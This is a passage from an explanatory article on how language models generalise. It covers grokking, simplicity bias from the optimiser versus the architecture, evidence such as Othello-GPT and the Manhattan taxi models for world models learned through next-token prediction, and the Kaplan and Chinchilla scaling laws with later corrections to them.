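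Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. They computed one loss keeping only the five frequencies, and another, on the training data, removing only those five. The network memorised the training data for about the first 1,400 steps. Between then and step 9,400, the loss with only the five frequencies began to fall and the training loss without them rose, which means the network was coming to depend on the trigonometric algorithm. The ordinary test loss hardly changed during this time, then fell between about steps 9,400 and 14,000 as the network lost its memorised answers.

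The sudden improvement in test accuracy was therefore the last stage of a gradual change. But calculating the two measures requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so researchers could not have used them to predict grokking in a task that nobody had analysed.

Weight decay accounts for the last stage in this experiment. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than computing them all by one method. Once the network has fitted the training data, the loss is almost flat, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the single method. Nanda and colleagues found that their network did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and that weaker weight decay delayed grokking. On this account, the general solution is selected by an explicit penalty rather than by implicit bias alone.

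*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that modest changes to the architecture can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same sums, so Nanda and colleagues had found one solution among several. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar et al., 2023) showed that grokking can occur without weight decay in a two-layer network. The network first fitted the data with its initial features almost unchanged, and generalised only when those features began to change.

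Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors in the softmax calculation. As a network becomes more confident about its training answers, these errors turn the remaining slopes into exact zeros, and learning stops. When the researchers changed the calculation to avoid this, networks grokked without weight decay or any other penalty. Weight decay can speed up grokking and prevent this failure, but it is not strictly necessary.

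Grokking also shows why the definition of simplicity matters. The trigonometric solution is simple in that it needs smaller weights than memorisation and handles every sum the same way. But it takes longer to learn, because several parts have to develop together before any of them helps much.

### Optimiser or architecture

The explanations so far have mostly concerned how gradient descent moves through parameter space. Mingard and colleagues argue that the architecture matters more. Picking a network's parameters at random produces some functions far more often than others, because many more parameter settings produce them. These common functions tend to be simple. On this view, gradient descent finds simple functions mainly because they occupy most of the available parameter space.

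Let P(f) be the probability that random parameters produce the function f. Among random networks that fit the training set S, the probability of f is P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit S. Mingard and colleagues compared this with the probability that SGD ends at f. They used yes-or-no classification tasks and treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a test set. For each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared.

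The probability that SGD finds a given function closely matched the probability of getting it by random sampling, for several architectures and for variants of SGD, including Adam. Among functions that fit the training data perfectly, the random-sampling probability varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions had low complexity and few test errors. This is good evidence that SGD and random sampling favour similar functions in these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about finite networks, because the estimates of the random-sampling probability, P(f)/P(S), rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

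In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) searched for solutions by random sampling. Their "guess and check" method sets every parameter to a random number between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training images, and repeats until a network gets all of them right. They used LeNet, a small image classifier, with over 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. They also found parameters for this network that fit all the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet networks from guess and check did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions which generalise well take up more of the parameter space.

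Chiang and colleagues say that SGD would do much better without the restriction to networks with a similar loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem: the starting weights, drawn from the range −1 to 1, are unusually large for SGD. They produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training effectively stops early. Guess and check is unaffected, because rescaling a layer of LeNet does not change which class gets the higher score.

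Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

They also ran SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training images perfectly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, so the optimiser contributes a good deal in this setting. But the 82.8% from random parameters is still far better than chance, and the architecture must account for that.

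Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check and no better with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture, at least for such small training sets. This effect probably isn't general, because in matrix factorisation, a standard theoretical test case, guess and check provably gets worse with width but better with depth.

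Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) studied networks whose weights take only two values, using a sampling method from physics that can handle larger training sets than guess and check. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The large gap that Peleg and Hein measured with 16 images might therefore be much smaller with thousands.

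A theorem supports the idea that architecture alone can favour solutions that generalise. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a large network of width W and depth D, with parameters drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a much smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data, then the large network's error rate is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because the large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, which together outweigh the solutions that generalise badly. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters but only doubles this bound. The theorem shows that a network can generalise without an optimiser that favours good solutions. It leaves open what real optimisers contribute, because nobody could carry out this random draw in practice.

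The two sides are also harder to separate than the debate suggests, because the architecture affects both how much space each function occupies and the path that gradient descent takes. In the example with target 5, replacing each weight with a product changed the solution from (2, 1) to (2.5, 0), even though the optimiser and the set of possible functions stayed the same.

Guess and check cannot answer this question for language models, because a network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's would need about 10⁴⁷ attempts to get ten next tokens right.

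## Why predicting text can require many different abilities

Simplicity bias and architecture help to determine which solution a network settles on, but they don't explain why a good solution to next-token prediction should include arithmetic, translation or programming. The usual explanation has five premises:

1. Much of the text that people write comes from processes such as calculating, arguing and playing games.
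2. Beyond some point, a model can predict this text better only by modelling the processes behind it.
3. A neural network can represent such models.
4. Gradient descent can find them.
5. A network can use what it learns this way on new tasks.

The first premise is hardly controversial, although text is an imperfect record of what produced it. People leave out steps, copy one another and write down wrong answers, and a model lowers its loss by predicting these too. Researchers have tested the other four premises, with mixed results.

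### Why memorising sums stops paying

Suppose the training text contains "2534 + 7261 = 9795" and each digit is a token. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that had memorised a million of these sums would recognise only about 1.2% of them. For the rest, it needs some way of working out the answer, and even partial rules help:

| What the model can work out | Penalty for "9795" |
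|---|---|
| Only that four digits follow | 9.2 |
| The last digit | 6.9 |
| The last digit, and the first digit apart from a possible carry | 5.3 |
| The whole sum, with carrying | 0 |

The figures assume that the model gives equal probability to every digit it can't work out. In the third row, it can add 2 and 7 but can't determine whether the hundreds will carry over. A carry occurs in about half of such sums, so the model gives the 9 a probability of 0.5. The full method needs only 200 facts (the 100 pairs of digits, each with and without a carry) to add numbers of any length.

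Memorising still makes sense for 2 + 2, which turns up constantly. A rule pays off when there are many different cases and each is rare. A model also meets most passages only once or a few times during pretraining, so a stored answer to a long sum seldom comes in useful again. (Long sums are themselves so rare that learning them hardly changes the average loss, which is one reason why GPT-3's arithmetic became a standard example in the debate about emergent abilities.)

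Researchers have found language models adding numbers by methods that differ from both looking up sums in a list and the way children learn to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The models combine the positions of two numbers to find the position of their sum, much as Nanda's small network did with its clock faces. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an internal feature that handles one case of the rule for last digits. It becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more probable.

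### Prediction as compression

Predicting text well and compressing it well are the same problem. A method called arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into a code that uses few bits for likely text and many for unlikely text. As *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) explains, the best code for a message takes −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model gives the message.

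The training loss measures the same thing with natural logarithms. In the earlier example, the penalties for "long and thanks for all the fish" added up to 8.21. Dividing by 0.693 gives about 12 bits, compared with about 260 at the usual eight bits per character. (The computer that unpacks the message needs its own copy of the model.)

The earlier trade-off between a crude shortcut and a better rule also applies to sums. Storing a four-digit answer takes 13.3 bits if its digits are unpredictable. If a description of column addition takes 2,000 bits, it is shorter than a list of answers once the list covers more than about 150 sums.

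The training loss doesn't penalize a model for its size, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. A large enough network could memorize every answer in its training text and reach the same training loss as one that had learned to add. Learning to add has an advantage over memorizing only on sums the network hasn't seen, so training favors it only if the text keeps supplying new ones.

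*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces this idea to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. It also reports that models' average benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well they compress outside text. We would expect this if better prediction required more abilities, but it is weak evidence that this is the cause, because models that compress well also tend to be larger and to have trained on more and better text.

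### The objection from surface statistics

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. On this view, a model can keep lowering its loss by learning more and finer correlations between words, without having to represent what the words are about.

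A correlation can also be part of a model of a process. For example, the rule for last digits is a correlation between three characters, but it is also part of addition. The objection is still a problem for the second premise, because a system can predict well while ignoring the process.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

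However, they also prove that for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, a model that identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence has recovered the rules completely. Nearly perfect prediction, though, may require almost none of those rules. Since no language model predicts perfectly, researchers have to examine a trained network to find out what it has learned.

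### A sentiment unit

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an early example, a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews without labels for what the text meant. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually a single character. The network was recurrent, an older design than the transformer. It read one byte at a time and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 units.

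After training the network for a month on four graphics cards, they found that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They tested the unit by using its final value alone to sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, which gave the right answer for 92.30% of them. A classifier that used all 4,096 units got 92.88%, so that one unit held nearly all the information about sentiment that the network had retained. An established method that learned directly from labelled reviews had scored 91.87%, and the best system at the time reached 94.09%.

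It makes sense that predicting reviews would call for a unit that tracks the writer's opinion. Someone who has complained for two sentences is more likely to write "disappointed" than "delighted", and a single unit can adjust the probabilities of thousands of such words at once.

The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers fixed its value at 1, the network produced favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it produced mostly unfavourable ones, with an occasional positive sentence. This is stronger evidence than the classification result, because information can be present inside a network without affecting its predictions.

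Radford and his co-authors chose Amazon reviews because they wanted the network to learn about sentiment, so they had planned for this ability even though the training objective didn't target it. But on a large set of Yelp business reviews, the network's representation scored 95.22%, slightly below a simple classifier that counted short word sequences. It did poorly on a test of how closely related two sentences were, which used descriptions of images and videos, whereas its training text contained only product reviews.

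### A board inside Othello-GPT

Sentiment is a fairly simple property of a text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a transformer would learn to track something more complicated. They chose Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each move places a disc and flips any enemy discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs, so a single move can change many squares.

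Their model, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The researchers gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no indication that C4 is next to B4. After training, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

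To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with the opening move C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on games starting with C5 was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal values. Each probe classified a square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes also work if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

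A probe can find information that the network itself doesn't use, so the decisive test was an intervention. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers ran the model on an unfinished game and read the board with their probe.
2. They chose one square, such as E6, and adjusted the model's internal values by gradient descent until the probe read a white disc there as black. The model's parameters stayed the same.
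3. They repeated the adjustment in each of the following layers, because the model partly restored the original board.
4. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

If the model used its internal board to predict moves, altering that board should have changed its predictions to match. Over 1,000 test cases, the model's original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. After the intervention, the average fell to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, and average errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which a stored list of familiar sequences could not have produced.

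Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence for the third and fourth premises, at least for a small world with exact rules. A transformer can represent such a world, and gradient descent can find the representation by training on next-token prediction alone. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

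### Good routes from an impossible map

Success on a small board doesn't show that a network will recover every world it learns to predict. Vafa, Chen and their co-authors tested this with taxi journeys in Manhattan, using real pickup and drop-off points. They turned each journey into a sequence containing its start, destination and directions, such as north or east, and trained transformers to predict the next direction.

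The models were excellent by ordinary standards. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal values 91% of the time.

The researchers then checked whether the models treated the same place consistently. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations for both. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored only 0.10, and a model trained on random walks through the streets scored only 0.50.

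When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors in an otherwise correct map don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map and repeated the reconstruction, the result was much closer to Manhattan.

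Detours showed why this mattered. At each turn, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one, and checked whether it could still reach the destination:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes after training on shortest routes | Valid routes after training on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
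| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A model that only has to predict drivers who always take the shortest route never needs to learn where a wrong turn leads. Random walks go down all the streets, so predicting them requires knowing more of the map. The random-walk model was also larger and trained on about 40 times as many tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a third model of the same size and architecture, trained on 1.7 billion tokens of slightly varied shortest routes, coped with detours about as badly as the shortest-route model.

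The same pattern appeared in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues tested the two versions of Othello-GPT from the original study, the version trained on random games treated identical boards consistently and handled forced moves well, but the version trained on championship games did neither. Experts play only a small fraction of the legal moves, and there were far fewer championship games to learn from. How much of a process a model learns seems to depend heavily on the range of situations in its training text.

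### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

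Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If the model had already been using Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn this.

The model predicted the forces badly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. The five formulas were all different, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

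A year later, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons for the failure. The first was that the original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so neighbouring positions started training as unrelated symbols. Even after 20 billion tokens, the model had learned only roughly which positions were close together, and without accurate distances it could not apply Newton's law.

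The second reason concerned how much of the past the model could see. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers directly on the coordinates of simplified orbits. They added noise to the inputs, which stopped small errors from building up, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Positions the model could see | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the ellipse |
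|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A model that sees only two positions can estimate the planet's motion and the force on it, but it needs more positions to fit an ellipse reliably. With 100, it can fit the whole curve. The models that could see more positions predicted the planet's future positions more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Here the more accurate models used Kepler's description rather than Newton's, even though the simulation had used Newton's law to generate the data.

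This changes how to read the second premise. The models learned something real about orbits, so it would be unfair to call what they learned "surface statistics". But training selects a model that predicts well from the available information, which may not be the model a physicist would choose or the one most useful for a different question.

The 2025 study found something similar in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. This is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which showed that a model uses its internal board to predict moves but didn't test whether it would use the same board for a new task.

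### From predicting text to new tasks

GPT-2 was the first prominent evidence that a language model could apply what it had learned to other tasks. In 2019, Radford and colleagues tested it on CoQA, a collection of conversations in which people ask questions about a passage. They gave GPT-2 the passage and the conversation so far, and let it continue the text. It scored 55 on a measure of word overlap with human answers, and matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples in CoQA.

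Along with the translation from French described earlier, this showed that one objective could produce several useful abilities. It didn't show how far those abilities extended beyond the training text, which probably contained many examples of very similar tasks.

A stricter test needs a task that the training text can't contain. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, long before modern programming languages existed. They then gave a series of these "vintage" models the HumanEval programming problems, with a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and 100 attempts at each problem.

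The vintage models solved some of them, and their performance improved slowly with size. But every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best answer, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing only a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, which a model could have learned from old books. Models with the same architecture trained on the modern web, which includes code, did far better.

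Some later text got past the filters. The model can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, so we can't be certain that its training data contained no computer code.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back further, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It got 43% right on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would give about 25%. Talkie got 56%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with little more than half as many parameters as the 1913 model, got 77%. Some of what the 1913 model learned from the older text carried over to questions written a century later, but its larger size didn't make up for what the text lacked. Part of the gap also comes from poor machine transcription of old books. Levine and colleagues found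 that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested a much smaller step beyond the training data. They trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 sums with the digits 1 to 9, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They then tested the networks on sums that involved zero, such as 4 + 9 − 5 + 0 = 8. The symbol 0 had appeared in training, but only as the last digit of answers such as 10.

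The networks failed, including those that had first learned to predict English text. Zero seems to be a special case, because the networks had no such trouble when the researchers held out other digits. Once the researchers added tens or hundreds of examples with zero, the networks improved substantially, and those with language pretraining needed about half as many examples as those without it. The researchers had removed numerals and mathematical symbols from most of the English text, leaving only common dates and times, so the networks had not simply learned arithmetic from it.

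These models are small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about the limits of the largest ones. The failures do show that the fifth premise can hold to different degrees. A network may apply an ability to a new task immediately, after a few examples in the prompt, or only after further training, though less than it would have needed without that ability.

### How far the argument goes

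The evidence supports a modest version of the argument, that training on text creates a pressure towards general abilities. Gradient descent favours whatever part of a process improves predictions of the training text, and a general rule has an advantage because it covers many cases at once, including new ones. Varied text strengthens this pressure because shortcuts fail more often, as they did for the models that learned Manhattan from random walks.

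We can't use the argument to predict which abilities a model will learn, or when. Someone who knows only that a model predicts orbits almost perfectly can't tell whether it has learned Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses or neither. Similarly, a network that can work out the first and last digits of a long sum might learn to carry soon afterwards, much later, or never, if it is too small or is trained on too few sums.

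## What scaling laws predict about the loss

Developers can often predict a model's loss to within a percent or two before training it, but they can't yet predict which abilities it will learn. To predict the loss, they use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of earlier and usually smaller training runs. The largest models are too expensive to train twice, so developers also use these formulas when deciding how large to make a model and how much text to train it on.

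### The formula, term by term

In a power law, doubling one quantity always multiplies another by the same factor, however large the first already is. For y = a/xᵇ, the factor is 2⁻ᵇ. If b is 1, each doubling of x halves y, but if b is 0.34, each doubling lowers y by only 21%. On a graph with logarithmic scales a power law is a straight line, which makes it easy to extend beyond the data. (There are several theories of why the loss of a network should follow one.)

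The most widely used scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula has two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and five constants that the researchers fit to the measured losses.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. No model can remove it, because a text can usually continue in several ways. Suppose the four probabilities given earlier for the word after "So long and thanks for", from 0.44 for "all" to 0.08 for "that", exactly match how often people choose each word. A perfect model would give the same probabilities, and its average loss at that point would still be 1.21.

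The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent every pattern in the text. The third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text with a limited number of updates. The amount of text and the number of updates increase together when a model reads each token once.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The first row below uses the figures for their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

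| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.890 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.052 | 0.111 | 1.853 |

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 0.018, and doubling the tokens lowers it by 0.029. Doubling both takes four times the computation and lowers the loss by 0.046. Doubling both again takes sixteen times the original computation and lowers the loss by only another 0.038. A developer would need 7.7 times as many parameters to halve the parameter term and 12 times as many tokens to halve the data term.

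Increasing only the number of parameters or only the number of training tokens eventually stops helping. A model with unlimited parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.853, the same loss as the 280-billion-parameter model in the last row.

### Opposite advice on model size

The formula implies that for any amount of training compute there is a best split between parameters and tokens. Two influential studies produced different estimates of that split.

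Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with GPT-2's 48 layers. They concluded that developers should use most of any extra computation to train larger models. The best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation. With 100 times the computation, the best model would be about 29 times as large and trained on about 3.5 times as much text.

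Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute would allow ten times as many of each. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. At each budget, the loss was lowest for a medium-sized model, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too few tokens. They then measured how the best size changed as the budget grew.

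By this account, most large models of the time were far too big for their training data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. To test the advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did predict text better, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This was strong evidence for the advice, though it was a single comparison at that scale.

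Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 training runs to test this, reproducing the older result and then changing one part of the method after another. The best model size grows as Cᵃ, and the table shows the exponent a for one of their two datasets.

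| Change to the method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| None (the older method) | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. In the older method it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the ideal training run for some small models. These models needed extra tokens to get through it, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with the budget. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference, and the last row matches their result without it.

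Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a model that has 8 layers and uses 512 numbers per token has about 25 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in its table. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.47 billion in its layers and 80 million in its table. Its total is 31 times that of the smaller model, but its count without the table is 59 times as large, so Kaplan's count exaggerates how fast models grow.

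Pearce and Song then simulated the older study. They used Chinchilla's formula to calculate losses for the same range of small models, left out the embedding tables, and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. Kaplan and colleagues had measured a real trend among small models, but it did not continue to large ones.

### Corrections to Chinchilla's constants

Chinchilla's published constants also had problems. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published graph, then refitted the formula to get E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the predictions worse.

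For Chinchilla itself, the new constants give a loss of 1.97, close to the original 1.94. But the part of that loss that more scale could remove shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. Two formulas can therefore give nearly the same loss for one model but different limits on how low any model's loss could go.

The new constants also remove an inconsistency between the formula and the model DeepMind trained. On a fixed compute budget, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when these two changes have equal and opposite effects on it, which happens when α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. For Chinchilla, the original constants make the left side 0.028 and the right side 0.046, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the new constants, both sides are about 0.028. The optimal ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter under the original formula,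 but it is about 20 under the new one, which is the ratio DeepMind used.

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original study's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, but the ratio stayed near 20 with either set. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model distorted the results more than multiplying them all by the same factor, because it changed the small models most. Leaving embedding tables out of the parameter counts had caused a similar distortion.

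*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing training computation. Smaller models take less computation to run, so developers often train them for longer. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more computation, but generating each token afterward would take half as much.

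### How much tuning a small-scale law needs

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaling laws exist for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters but are easy to miss without enough tuning of the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Researchers had come to distrust laws fitted to models this small. The team fitted its law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 and 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried many random combinations of hyperparameters and used the best results.

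| Combinations tried at each size | What the fit looked like |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Still too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A clear law, but poor predictions for larger models |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so much tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such combination 28% of the time for the small model and 73% of the time for the larger one. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per character matters. If a token averages four characters, that gap is a difference of 0.28 in the loss, which is more than any amount of further scaling could remove from Chinchilla's loss.

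A study that tries only a few hyperparameter combinations therefore tends to overstate the losses of its smallest models, which can exaggerate the benefit of size. The loss of larger models is less sensitive to the combination chosen. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly how many independent settings affect the loss near its best value, fell to one as models grew.

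The method of counting parameters mattered less. All six methods produced a reasonable law, although Pearce and Song had found that the choice could change the best split between parameters and tokens. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, even though it had barely changed the best split in the experiments of Porian and colleagues. A detail that hardly affects how to divide a budget can therefore still matter a great deal for predicting the loss.

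The extensive search is practical because, when data grow in proportion to parameters, the compute needed for a run grows with the square of the model's size. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training more than 60,000 models with 4 million parameters each.

But tuning did not make distant predictions reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each to a different sample of 128 runs on models with up to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because their estimates of E varied widely. At small sizes the other two terms are so large that the data barely constrain E, yet at very large sizes E makes up most of the loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise shows that forecasts become less certain farther from the data, even when the floor is known and the power law is correct.

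An unreliable estimate of E can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, one that rescales the numbers before each block (pre-norm) and one that rescales them afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate E for each version, the curves eventually crossed, and post-norm was predicted to do better at larger sizes. When both versions shared the same E, pre-norm was predicted to remain better. They chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune.

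### Accuracy on the largest models

Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down. Their formulas had no floor, E, so the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss the available data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at very roughly 10²⁴ operations and a trillion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 times that much computation. Later formulas include a floor, which avoids the contradiction.

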